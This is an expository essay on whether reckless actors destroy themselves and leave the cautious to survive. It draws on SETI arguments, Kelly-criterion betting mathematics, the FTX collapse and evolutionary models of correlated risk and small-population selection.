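# Whether reckless actors destroy themselves and leave the cautious to survive

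## The argument and the conditions it needs

Some technologies strengthen whoever adopts them but also expose the adopter to disaster. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and engineered pathogens are another. The actor may be a firm, a state or a civilization, as long as it can grow, shrink or perish. A reckless actor accepts a higher chance of self-inflicted catastrophe in exchange for faster growth or more power. Restraint means forgoing or delaying the technology and accepting slower growth or less power.

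One prediction is that, in the long run, competition rewards reckless actors and the restrained dwindle. Another is that reckless actors sooner or later destroy or cripple themselves, leaving mostly careful ones. If the second prediction were right, actors would benefit from being cautious even if nobody enforced caution. Whether it is right depends on several conditions that its proponents have mostly left unstated.

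### Why restraint might lose

Bostrom (2004), a philosopher, gave the first prediction a general form in *The Future of Human Evolution*. A power that spends part of its resources on anything other than productivity falls behind rivals that do not, and in the long run it becomes marginal, dies out or stops the spending. Bostrom had in mind leisure, play and even conscious experience, which future minds might shed to work more efficiently, but the reasoning applies to any policy that diverts resources from productivity, including restraint. A government can protect what it values inside its own borders by taxing or banning the ruthless, but selection then acts among governments, and the one that protected its values is at a disadvantage. Only what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, escapes this, because it has no outside competitors. Powers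 that expect their rivals to overtake them may even abandon restraint in advance.

There is at least one plausible historical case, the spread of farming, which Assadi discusses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced, and probably few would have chosen the change if anyone had been able to choose. Assadi calls a larger-scale repetition of this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. Three things could in principle prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many separate actors, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore what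 its neighbours are doing.

Restraint survives in places today. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer and would presumably make them more competitive by providing cheaper energy. Assadi suspects that this room for restraint is temporary. Incomes are now far above subsistence, so societies can afford expensive preferences, and technology changes too fast for selection to weed out the practices that are uncompetitive at any given level of technology.

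Both writers exclude the largest catastrophes. Bostrom assumes that no sudden cataclysm ends life, and later concedes that leaving out doomsday weapons is "not an innocuous supposition". Assadi's evolutionary futures are those that remain if humanity avoids near-term extinction. The counter-argument begins with smaller disasters, which destroy only the actor that caused them.

### The counter-argument

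Stated as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Recklessness raises an actor's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that its own conduct sets off a catastrophe.
2. The damage falls mainly on its author. The catastrophe is local, in other words, and not a shared one that destroys the others too.
3. Enough time passes for the difference in hazard rates to tell, and no reckless actor wins outright in the meantime.
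4. The survivors stay cautious.

If all four conditions hold, the share of cautious actors rises. But a shared catastrophe would kill cautious actors too. If time is short, most reckless actors will still be around. And if the survivors relax once the danger has passed, the process starts over.

In a simple example, a thousand reckless actors have a hazard rate of 1% a year and a thousand restrained ones have a rate of 0.1%. After a century, about 366 reckless actors and 905 restrained ones remain. If each surviving reckless actor grows by 3% a year and each restrained one by 2%, the growth advantage, meaning the difference between the two growth rates while both kinds survive, is one percentage point. Compounded over the century, that difference makes each surviving reckless actor about 2.65 times the size of a restrained one. The reckless group then holds 52% of the two groups' combined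 total.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can lose to another. It can go extinct, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Here the cautious outnumber the reckless by more than two to one but do not hold the larger share of the wealth. Much of the disagreement over whether survival favours restraint comes from people measuring different outcomes.

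### Origins in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The counter-argument took shape among astronomers who wanted to know how many civilizations they might hear from. In 1961 Frank Drake wrote an equation for that number. Its last term, L, is how long a civilization transmits or, more loosely, how long it lasts. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, recalls how the Cold War influenced the early guesses. Several pioneers of the field thought that as many as 99% of civilizations would destroy themselves long before they could contact Earth.

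The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner was one of those pioneers. In a 1961 paper that Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII* quotes, he traced technology largely to two motives, "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life", and argued that both destroy a civilization that fails to control them in time. If the drive for supremacy produces powerful technology, then growth and danger have a common source, and an actor cannot easily reduce one without reducing the other.

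Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, wrote that weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years and that each changeover might upset the balance of power. As an illustration, not based on data, he assumed a 10% chance of war at each changeover. The chance of continued peace is then 0.9 after one changeover and 0.81 after two, and it falls below one half between the sixth and seventh, after about 46 years. This is a hazard rate of roughly 1.5% a year. The 46 years ended in 2019 without such a war, an outcome that had about a 50% chance under the model.

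Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, listed self-destruction, overpopulation and genetic decline as crises that emerging civilizations in general should expect to face. He thought that survivors must have stabilised themselves against every possible crisis, perhaps so thoroughly that "no desire for any great enterprise is left or allowed", and that they might slide into a stagnation they could not reverse. On this account, elimination does favour restraint, but it may favour so much that the survivors stop attempting anything ambitious.

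The best-known version of the argument is Sagan's hopeful one in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Civilizations discover science and quickly gain the means to alter their world. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Sagan later calls the character of far-future humans "only a matter of natural selection". If people become even slightly more violent or shortsighted than they are now, they will almost certainly have no future, so any descendants who reach the stars will be more prudent than their ancestors. Sagan did not equate prudence with refusing technology, because asteroids and comets eventually threaten every planet, and a civilization too cautious to develop space travel would also perish.

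In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) extended the argument from prudence to good behaviour. They reasoned that noncooperation is risky, so noncooperative civilizations may tend to have shorter lives, and a long-lived civilization that explores the galaxy may have given up aggression. This was one of several reasons they gave to expect friendly aliens; another was the suggestion that fast-growing civilizations collapse. They acknowledged that evolution might just as well produce less friendly civilizations.

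Keith Cooper, who wrote a book on the assumptions behind SETI, thinks it is a mistake to infer peacefulness from survival. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue with the site's Paul Gilster, he points out that a xenophobic civilization could be peaceful at home and murderous towards everyone else, and that a dictatorship could keep the peace on a planet where nobody is free. The objection is sound, because elimination removes only the traits that kill their bearers. A civilization that is careful with its own weapons could still survive while preying on weaker neighbours. Sagan recognized this in a footnote in *Pale Blue Dot*, which imagines survivors keeping quiet for fear of a civilization that wants territory or wants to put down potential competitors. Gilster cites the blunter view of James Trefil and Michael Summers, who expect aliens to be no gentler than humans,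 since evolution rewards the hiker who outruns a companion over the one who stops to help. Cooper is wary of that view too, because humanity is a sample of one and a harsh enough planet might reward cooperation.

The inference is weaker still because some reckless actors survive by luck. In the numerical example, they make up 29% of the actors alive after a century.

The extraterrestrial setting also makes two of the premises unusually easy to satisfy. Light years of empty space keep one civilization's catastrophe from reaching the others; in Sagan's phrase, worlds are "quarantined from one another". And civilizations that never meet do not compete, so a careful one is at no competitive disadvantage if a careless one grows faster. States and firms on one planet have no such protection. Even among the stars, it may not last. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the observation that competition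 starts again each time civilizations from different planets meet.

### Selection by elimination

Sagan called the process natural selection, which is only half right. In ordinary natural selection, organisms vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. A useful trait multiplies, and its many copies give further improvements more chances to arise. But planetary civilizations need not have offspring. Sagan and von Hoerner described selection by elimination, in which the mix of actors changes because some kinds perish more often, whether or not any of them reproduce. If a cupboard is stocked with thin and thick glasses and the thin ones break more often, it will hold mostly thick ones after twenty years of washing up, even though no glass has reproduced or become thicker.

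The cupboard also shows how weak the process is. The process only removes actors, so it raises the proportion of cautious ones while lowering the total, and if no actors were cautious to begin with, eventually none are left. Unlike glasses, though, states and civilizations change while they exist, and one that lasts a long time has more opportunities to pick up habits and institutions that help it last longer.

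Biologists have argued over this kind of selection in debates about the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps to keep the Earth habitable. There is only one biosphere and it has no offspring, so ordinary natural selection among biospheres cannot have shaped it. W. Ford Doolittle and others have tried to make the hypothesis respectable by appealing to selection for persistence instead. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson 2026) criticises that programme and distinguishes two forms of the idea. Selection by survival works across many entities, of which the fragile ones disappear. Sequential selection can work on a single entity, which repeatedly breaks down and reorganises until it reaches a stable arrangement. A lone civilization might become cautious through sequential selection, provided that none of its breakdowns is final.

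Selection by survival favours restraint only if actors differ in how reckless they are, each keeps its disposition for a long time, there are a fair number of them, they run the risk often enough, and the reckless perish at a higher rate because they are reckless. Sagan takes most of these conditions for granted in his sketch.

The argument requires that reckless civilizations destroy themselves at a higher rate than cautious ones. If 99% of civilizations destroy themselves, as the early pessimists supposed, but all face the same hazard, then the surviving 1% are a random sample of the original population and on average no wiser than the rest. Nobody has data that could settle whether the hazard differs between the two types. Gertz thinks L will stay unknown until somebody makes contact with another civilization and asks.

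Having more actors both strengthens and weakens the argument. With only two or three, chance decides which of them fall. With many, the averages become reliable, but some exceptions can also be expected. A reckless actor with a hazard rate of 1% a year has a 37% chance of lasting a century. Among ten such actors with independent risks, there is a 99% chance that at least one lasts that long, and it will have had a hundred years of faster growth.

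Repeated trials are rare when the danger keeps changing. Assadi's remark about the speed of technological change applies to elimination as much as to growth. If weapons are replaced every seven years, as von Hoerner supposed, a population that has lost the members who were careless with one generation of weapons may be little better prepared for the next.

The argument needs actors to keep the same character over time, which may be its most demanding condition. According to Assadi, one main reason the values of societies drift is that people die and their successors disagree with them. Baum and colleagues note that a civilization may contain rival factions, and that its conduct could change abruptly if power shifted between them. A state that behaves recklessly for thirty years, with a 1% chance of disaster each year, has a 74% chance of coming through unharmed. Its next government may be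 prudent and will still own whatever the reckless one gained.

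## How repeated gambles ruin a single actor

An actor can perish in one disaster or shrink through partial losses that its gains never make up for. The mathematics of partial losses comes from the study of how much to stake on a bet that favours the gambler. A gambler who keeps staking too much will almost surely lose nearly everything in the end, even if the odds are favourable on every bet.

### The Kelly rule

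Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire and bets on them at even money, so that a win pays as much as the stake. Let p be the probability of winning and f the fraction of current capital that the gambler stakes each time. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns this chain of multiplications into a sum, and over many bets the share of wins settles at p. The long-run growth rate, the average growth of the logarithm of capital per bet, is therefore

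g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is (2p − 1 − f)/(1 − f²), which is positive when f is below 2p − 1 and negative when f is above it. The best fraction is therefore f* = 2p − 1. Betting more than that slows growth and eventually makes it negative. Pérez Marco (2014) states as a theorem in *On Pareto Theory of Circulation of Elites* that ruin is almost sure above the fraction at which growth falls to zero.

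If a gambler wins 60% of coin flips, their capital grows fastest when they stake 20% of it on each flip, and it shrinks over time if they stake more than about 39%. The table shows what happens to a starting capital of 1.

| Stake | Growth rate per round | Median after 100 rounds | Mean after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | +2.0% | 7.5 | 51 |
| 30% | +1.5% | 4.4 | 339 |
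| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 0.03 | 13,800 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

Kelly proved that a gambler who stakes the best fraction of their money on each bet will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. A gambler who stakes nothing never makes any money, and so falls behind even one who stakes 30% when the best fraction is 20%. If dangerous technologies resemble this coin, an actor that refuses all of them will fall behind a moderately reckless one.

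### Why the mean and the typical outcome diverge

If a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each round and stakes half their capital, expected capital rises by 10% a round, because 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. Yet one win and one loss, in either order, leave the gambler with 75% of the original money. Six wins and four losses, the expected share over ten rounds, leave 71%, while mean capital after ten rounds is 2.6 times the starting amount.

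The gap comes from a few very lucky gamblers. After 100 rounds at this stake, only about 24% of gamblers are ahead. Roughly one in 800 has won at least 75 of the 100 flips, and together these gamblers hold more than nine-tenths of all the money. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* describes this gap as the difference between averaging over many gamblers at once and following one gambler through time. A single actor has only its own history and can't draw on the winnings of luckier gamblers, though this argument doesn't carry over directly to populations of gamblers.

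This result depends on compounding. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. A loss this week doesn't shrink next week's stake, so he should maximise his expected gain by betting the whole dollar. Overbetting is dangerous when each loss leaves less capital to earn later gains, as it does for a firm that reinvests its profits.

### The biased-coin experiment

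In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) tested whether people find the rule for themselves. They gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Subjects could bet any part of their balance on either side and kept their final balance, up to a $250 cap they learned of only as they approached it.

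Only 21% of the players reached the cap, which Haghani and Dewey counted as finishing with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, which meant ending with less than $2. In simulations, a player who staked a constant 10% to 20% of the balance reached the cap 95% of the time. Only five of the 61 players had heard of the Kelly rule, and one of those five broke even after about 100 flips.

The players staked 15% on average, which is below the Kelly fraction, but inconsistent betting hurt them. They bet too little, then too much, and 18 of them put everything on a single flip, which carries a 40% chance of ruin for a bet on heads and 60% for a bet on tails. A policy can be cautious on average and still be ruinous if it allows a few enormous bets. These results fit badly with Pérez Marco's explanation of why rich families lose their fortunes, which assumes that people stake too much on average.

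The subjects were betting small sums, not their life savings, so they had less reason for caution than the formula assumes. Other evidence suggests better human judgement. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects behaved roughly as if they valued the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses were multiplicative, and wealth itself when they were additive.

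In one of Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who staked 40% a flip, just over the threshold for ruin, still had about a 70% chance of exceeding the cap. The game ended there, so they didn't have to risk their winnings on further flips. An actor that overbets but can stop after reaching its goal is much safer than one that must keep playing.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, publicly defended a view incompatible with Kelly's limit. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), he agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total welfare they produce. Cowen (2024) reproduces what followed in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that such a person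 should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about the expected total. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing. *fermi paradox and the st petersburg paradox* quotes his first response, which stipulated that the two Earths must not interact, since otherwise a second one might not double the value.

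Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes an interview in which Rob Wiblin argued that a second ten billion dollars does little for its owner but may do nearly as much good as the first if given away, so altruists should be much more willing to gamble. Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed. But a risk-neutral player stakes everything on every favourable bet. For an even-money bet on a 51% coin, the Kelly stake is only 2% of the player's money. Someone who stakes everything each time has about one chance in 840 of surviving ten rounds, even though the expected value rises by 22%.

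FTX collapsed in November 2022. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that customers, investors and lenders were short over $11 billion. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan connected the crime to Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy and described him as willing to bet "the continued existence of life on earth" on a coin toss.

FTX's failure is weak evidence about overbetting. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and the appeals court found that he had spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments while assuring them that it was safe. Theft on that scale can sink a firm whatever the size of its bets. People also discuss FTX because it failed, and a risk-neutral founder with better luck might be running a respected company today. The case does show that somebody who openly rejected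 limits on risk could build the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange before it failed.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades criticising the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth, but he didn't dispute its mathematics. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 paper, he conceded that anyone who follows the rule will almost certainly beat him if they play long enough. He still declined to bet that way because it didn't match his own taste for risk. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011) argues against the belief that a long enough series of bets makes the rule right for everybody.

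On the 60% coin, a person who values money by its square root should stake 38% of their wealth every round, just below the threshold for ruin. A more cautious person, for whom the value of wealth w is −1/w, should stake 10%. Both stakes are correct given how each person values money, and they stay the same even if a million rounds lie ahead.

The usual reply is that Samuelson's objection concerns what a rational actor should choose, while the argument about reckless actors concerns who will still be large, or alive, after many rounds, whatever they wanted. The square-root bettor, for example, is content with the gamble but will very probably fall far behind. Kelly himself wrote that his criterion had nothing to do with the value the gambler attached to money.

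I think that answers Samuelson as far as survival is concerned, but selection may need a great deal of time.

 

After 100 rounds with the 60% coin, a gambler who stakes the optimal 20% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 30%. It takes about a thousand rounds for that chance to reach 95%. If each round is one of von Hoerner's seven-year weapons changeovers, a thousand rounds take about 7,000 years. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that the long run can also be very long for risky business ventures. Stearns (2000) warns that in evolution, risk-prone strategies may outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations when bad years are rare.

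### Limits of the rule

Even a gambler who follows the Kelly rule exactly can do badly. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly betting but reports a simulation in which gamblers started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% on the stake. In 1,000 trials, 166 Kelly bettors ended with more than a hundred times their starting money, but 130 failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest had $18 left. When bettors staked half the Kelly amount, their money grew more slowly, but their worst result was $145.

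*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) gives a more extreme example, a coin that wins 99% of the time. The Kelly stake is 98% of capital, and over 252 flips there is a 92% chance of at least one loss, which wipes out 98% of the gambler's money. Six straight wins would make up for that loss, but a state that lost 98% of its population probably couldn't recover, because states stop working below a certain size. Such actors should stake less than the Kelly formula implies.

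The formula also requires the gambler to know the odds. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, note that errors in estimating them can lead to overbetting and then ruin. Someone who believes that the 60% coin wins 70% of the time will stake 40% and slowly go broke, despite appearing to follow the formula. Nobody knows the odds of a new weapon or pathogen nearly that well. Underbetting is less harmful, since half the best stake still produces about three-quarters of the best growth, while double the best stake loses money over time.

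The best level of restraint also depends on how much steady growth matters. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the growth rate by its variability, and by that measure the best choice on the same 60% coin is not to bet at all.

### Total loss

A single actor can rebuild after a partial loss, but not after losing everything. If every round carries the same chance of total loss, however small, the actor's long-run growth rate is minus infinity, no matter how much it gains in the good rounds.

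If an actor faces a constant hazard rate h, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which falls towards zero as t grows. At 0.1% a year, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. Halving the hazard rate doubles the time it takes to reach any given cumulative risk of ruin, but eventual ruin remains certain.

An actor has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard keeps falling fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and declines smoothly, halving every century, the total over all future time is about 0.144, and half of that falls in the first hundred years. The chance of surviving forever is then e^(−0.144), or about 87%. If the hazard instead stays level through each century and halves at the end of it, the chance is about 82%.

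A slower decline in the hazard may not be enough to prevent eventual ruin. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls to half that after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three, continuing in the same pattern. The actor then has a 79% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 40% chance of lasting a million, but its chance of lasting forever is still zero.

Over long periods, how fast an actor reduces its hazard can matter more than where it started. A reckless actor that starts at 1% a year but halves its hazard every twenty years has a 75% chance of surviving forever. A restrained actor with a constant hazard of 0.1% a year starts out ten times safer, but its chance of still being alive falls below 75% after about 290 years. New technologies can undo progress in reducing hazard. If each century brings a new danger that carries a 5% risk of extinction before the actor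 masters it, the chance of surviving twenty centuries is 36%, and it keeps falling as long as new dangers arrive.

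## When faster growth outweighs self-inflicted losses

A group of actors can keep growing for centuries even if every member is certain to die eventually, as long as the survivors gain more than the group loses through deaths.

### The growth condition

Suppose that disasters strike actors independently and that the spillover fraction, the chance that one actor's catastrophe also destroys a given other actor, is zero. Reckless actors perish at a hazard rate h_R while the living ones grow at a rate g_R, so the expected size of the reckless group as a whole grows at g_R − h_R. For the cautious group the corresponding rate is g_C − h_C. The reckless group is therefore expected to grow, relative to the cautious one, at the rate

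(g_R − g_C) − (h_R − h_C),

which is the growth advantage minus the extra hazard. If the result is positive, the reckless group gains ground on average even though its members die more often. In the earlier example of a thousand reckless and a thousand restrained actors, the growth advantage was 1 percentage point and the extra hazard 0.9 points, which is why the two groups ended the century almost level.

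Suppose reckless actors grow two percentage points a year faster than cautious ones but face an extra one-point annual risk of destruction, while the cautious actors are perfectly safe. After 200 years, each reckless actor has only a 13.5% chance of being alive, but any that survives is about 55 times the size of a cautious one. Multiplying the two gives a 7.4-fold rise in the expected ratio of reckless to cautious size. The number of actors doesn't affect this average, but it does affect which outcome is likely.

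| Reckless actors, facing as many cautious ones | Chance that all the reckless are gone by year 200 | Average reckless share of total size in year 200 | Year when the chance that all are gone reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 13% | 69 |
| 10 | 23% | 68% | 270 |
| 100 | 1 in 2 million | 87% | 498 |

With one actor on each side, the 7.4-fold average comes entirely from a small chance of an enormous lead. Far more often the cautious actor ends up with everything, and the reckless actor's average share falls from 50% to 13%. With ten on each side, the cautious actors come out ahead only if all ten reckless actors perish. A single reckless survivor outweighs all ten cautious actors combined, with about 85% of the total.

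Larger numbers delay the extinction of reckless actors less than one might expect. Starting with ten times as many adds only about 230 years to the time by which all of them have probably perished, and even a million would probably be gone after about 1,420 years. A population that never gains new members eventually dies out, however fast its members grow.

Faster growth can outweigh self-inflicted losses if it produces new actors and not just bigger ones. A reckless empire that only gets larger is still one actor, and one disaster can end it. But suppose that reckless actors found colonies or inspire imitators at a rate of 2% a year, and that each actor runs a separate 1% yearly risk of destroying itself. A line that starts with one founder then has an even chance of lasting forever, and a group that starts with ten founders dies out only about once in a thousand cases.

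A growth advantage can also end while the hazard continues. Cautious actors may copy the profitable parts of a technology while the reckless still have to guard the weapons they built. If the two-point advantage lasts only 50 years, the expected ratio peaks at 1.65 times its starting value. It then declines by about 1% a year, returning to its starting value in year 100 and falling to 37% of it by year 200. If instead the hazard ends after 50 years and the growth advantage continues, 61% of the reckless actors survive and the expected ratio reaches 33 times its starting value by year 200. Much therefore depends on whether the hazard ends before the growth advantage does.

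### Independent and correlated risks

All of this assumes that disasters strike separately. In 1969 the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen showed that growth can be very different when they don't. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, state the result in terms of offspring. In the long run, a population grows at the arithmetic mean of the gamble its members take if each individual's luck is independent, but at the lower geometric mean if they all share the same luck.

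In one example, a safe option yields one offspring and a risky option yields either 4 or 0.25, with equal probability. Under independent luck, half the risk-takers quadruple in every generation and half shrink to a quarter, so the population multiplies by 2.125. Under shared luck, the population is in the same position as Kelly's lone gambler. A good generation and a bad one cancel out, since 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the population does not grow.

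If the hundred reckless actors in the table above shared the same luck, together they would be as fragile as one. For example, if they all relied on the same flawed reactor design, so that a single event would destroy them all, the chance that all were gone by year 200 would be 86% instead of one in two million. This correlation among the reckless differs from spillover onto bystanders, because the event need not harm the cautious actors.

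Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, describe a population with an 80% chance of sunshine and a 20% chance of rain in each generation. One action yields three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. If each individual has its own weather, always betting on sunshine is the best policy and yields 2.4 offspring on average. If everyone has the same weather, a population that always bets on sunshine dies out the first time it rains and has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The fastest-growing type under shared weather bets on sunshine 80% of the time and on rain 20% of the time, and it multiplies by about 1.82 a generation. The individuals that bet on rain seem to sacrifice themselves for the group, but Zhang and colleagues argue that selection on individuals with correlated risks is enough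 to produce this apparent sacrifice.

Selection of this kind may have shaped human psychology. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many Americans avoided flying for a year and drove instead, which is more dangerous, and a substantial number died as a result. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, suggest that such dread may have evolved in response to events like storms, which can kill a large proportion of a gene's carriers at once.

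Heller and Nehama extended the Lewontin–Cohen result to populations in which only some members take a shared gamble. If half choose the gamble of 4 or 0.25 and half play safe, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and by 0.625 in bad ones, equivalent to steady growth of 25% a generation. The population doesn't grow if everybody gambles or if everybody plays safe. In general, nobody should gamble if the gamble's arithmetic mean does not exceed the safe return. Everybody should gamble if even its harmonic mean, which is lower than the geometric mean, at least equals the safe return. Between those limits, a mixture grows fastest. In a simulation of 10.7 million choices, a population that always gambled fell 30.2% short of the best possible growth, and one that never gambled fell 29.8% short.

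That finding would count against both pure recklessness and pure restraint, but it applies poorly to rivals. In the model, bold and cautious individuals have the same genes and every generation has the same mix of both, so whichever kind did well replenishes the other. A firm that runs many ventures can work this way, but competing states do not replenish each other.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, joined independent and correlated risk in a single formula. If fluctuations are small and two types are equally common, selection tends to favour the type with the higher value of

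μ − ρσ²/2.

Here μ is a type's mean reproductive success, σ² is the variance in an individual's success, and ρ is the correlation in success between two individuals of that type. At ρ = 0 only the mean matters, and at ρ = 1 the expression is approximately the geometric mean. Suppose a reckless type averages 1.02 with a variance of 0.08, while a cautious type always gets exactly 1. The reckless type has the advantage if its ρ is below 0.5. Frank also treats 1/ρ as the effective number of independent individuals, so even a very large group with a correlation of 0.1 spreads its risk only about as well as ten independent individuals.

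Frank thinks the slogan that selection maximises the geometric mean misleads as often as it helps, partly because it ignores how common each type is. Success is relative, so when a common type has a bad year, it lowers the average and leaves room for others. A rare type has little effect on the average, so it suffers almost no penalty for variance. In the example above, with perfect correlation, the reckless type tends to spread while it makes up less than a quarter of the population and to shrink once it makes up more. Both types persist only if the population is divided among many places where conditions vary independently. In a single place, chance eventually removes one of them, more often the one with the lower geometric mean.

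Correlation between parents' and offspring's outcomes can also help a risky group. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) considers a population in which nobody dies and each individual has a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of a birth rate of zero. If each newborn draws its own rate, the population grows by 0.5% a year. If newborns inherit their parent's rate and each individual draws a new one only about once a century, the population grows by more than 4% a year, because families with the higher rate make up a growing share of it. In the same way, reckless actors whose gambles succeed could sustain a group in which most members fail, if their successors keep the gains.

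### Selection in small populations

Even independent risks put the bold at a disadvantage if there are few competitors. Suppose one of ten equal-sized actors makes a fair double-or-nothing bet. If it loses, its share of the total falls from 10% to zero. If it wins, its share rises only to 18.2%, because its gain also enlarges the total. The bet leaves its expected size unchanged but cuts its expected share to 9.1%. Among a thousand actors, the same bet would barely reduce its expected share. The geneticist John Gillespie expressed the penalty as the variance divided by the population size, a result Frank derives as a special case of the general theory.

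Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated how risk-taking evolves. Each individual inherited a strategy and made one bet in its life. The bet could be a certain payoff of 1, a 50% chance of 2 or a 10% chance of 10, for example, and every possible bet had the same average payoff. In populations of 100, individuals chose bets with an average winning probability of 0.69 after 950 generations, across 1,000 runs. The average would have been 0.5 if selection had favored neither caution nor risk. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference for caution. Caution evolved again when Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 individuals into 128 groups of 128, even if many individuals migrated between groups. It evolved only if the bet was a rare event with a large effect on lifetime success, which is also true of the gambles that could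 destroy a state.

Other simulations show that the bias toward caution is weak. In Hintze and colleagues' *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, individuals with a sure payoff of 10 competed against others who got 5 or 15 with equal probability. The cautious type took over in 53% to 56% of runs, and this hardly varied between populations of 10 and 1,000. Variance is a greater disadvantage in small populations, but chance also plays a larger part in them, and the two effects roughly offset each other. The runs stopped after 950 generations, which may have been too early for the tiny disadvantage in a large population to show. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports the opposite result, that risky preferences evolve when more types compete in a finite population. The small number of great powers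 is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to expect them to be prudent.

### Too few global powers

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor and the convicted terrorist known as the Unabomber, argued that a world with a few dominant powers cannot evolve restraint. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) recounts that Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, and that he wanted a revolution to end industrial society by force. Moen rejects that programme because it rests on highly implausible ethical premises, including that the benefits of technology have almost no value. Kaczynski's evolutionary argument doesn't depend on those premises.

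Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, illustrates the first step of his argument with rival kingdoms in a forested region. The kingdoms that clear the most land grow the most food, support the most people and field the largest armies. A kingdom that spares its trees for the future falls to its neighbours. Eventually only the reckless kingdoms remain, and they all collapse when the deforestation causes an ecological disaster. Restraint would have helped at that point, but the kingdoms that practised it have already been conquered.

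In the second step, Kaczynski argues that evolution can produce bodies whose cells cooperate but could not produce a world order whose members do. He says mammals' bodies came from millions of rounds of trial and error, usually with at least several million individuals in each generation. There are only dozens or perhaps hundreds of contenders for global dominance, which he considers "too few individuals" for selection to work on. Fast transport and communication also connect them all, so the failure of any one shakes the entire system. Only a few errors can occur before the system breaks down and the trial and error ends. Kaczynski doubts that a single world power would be any safer, because its factions would resume their destructive competition once they no longer faced an outside enemy.

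The two steps are hard to reconcile, because if the great powers are too few for selection to make them careful, they may also be too few for selection to make them reckless. Kaczynski could reply that ordinary defeats are common and catastrophes rare, so powers get much more practice at beating their rivals than at avoiding ruin. His comparison with mammals also sets a very high standard, since building a complex body takes millions of generations and weeding out the reckless does not. If two reckless powers each face a 1% annual risk of collapse and two cautious ones each face a 0.1% risk, there is a 78% chance that more cautious powers than reckless ones will be left after a century. But this calculation assumes that one power's collapse leaves the others standing, which Kaczynski denied.

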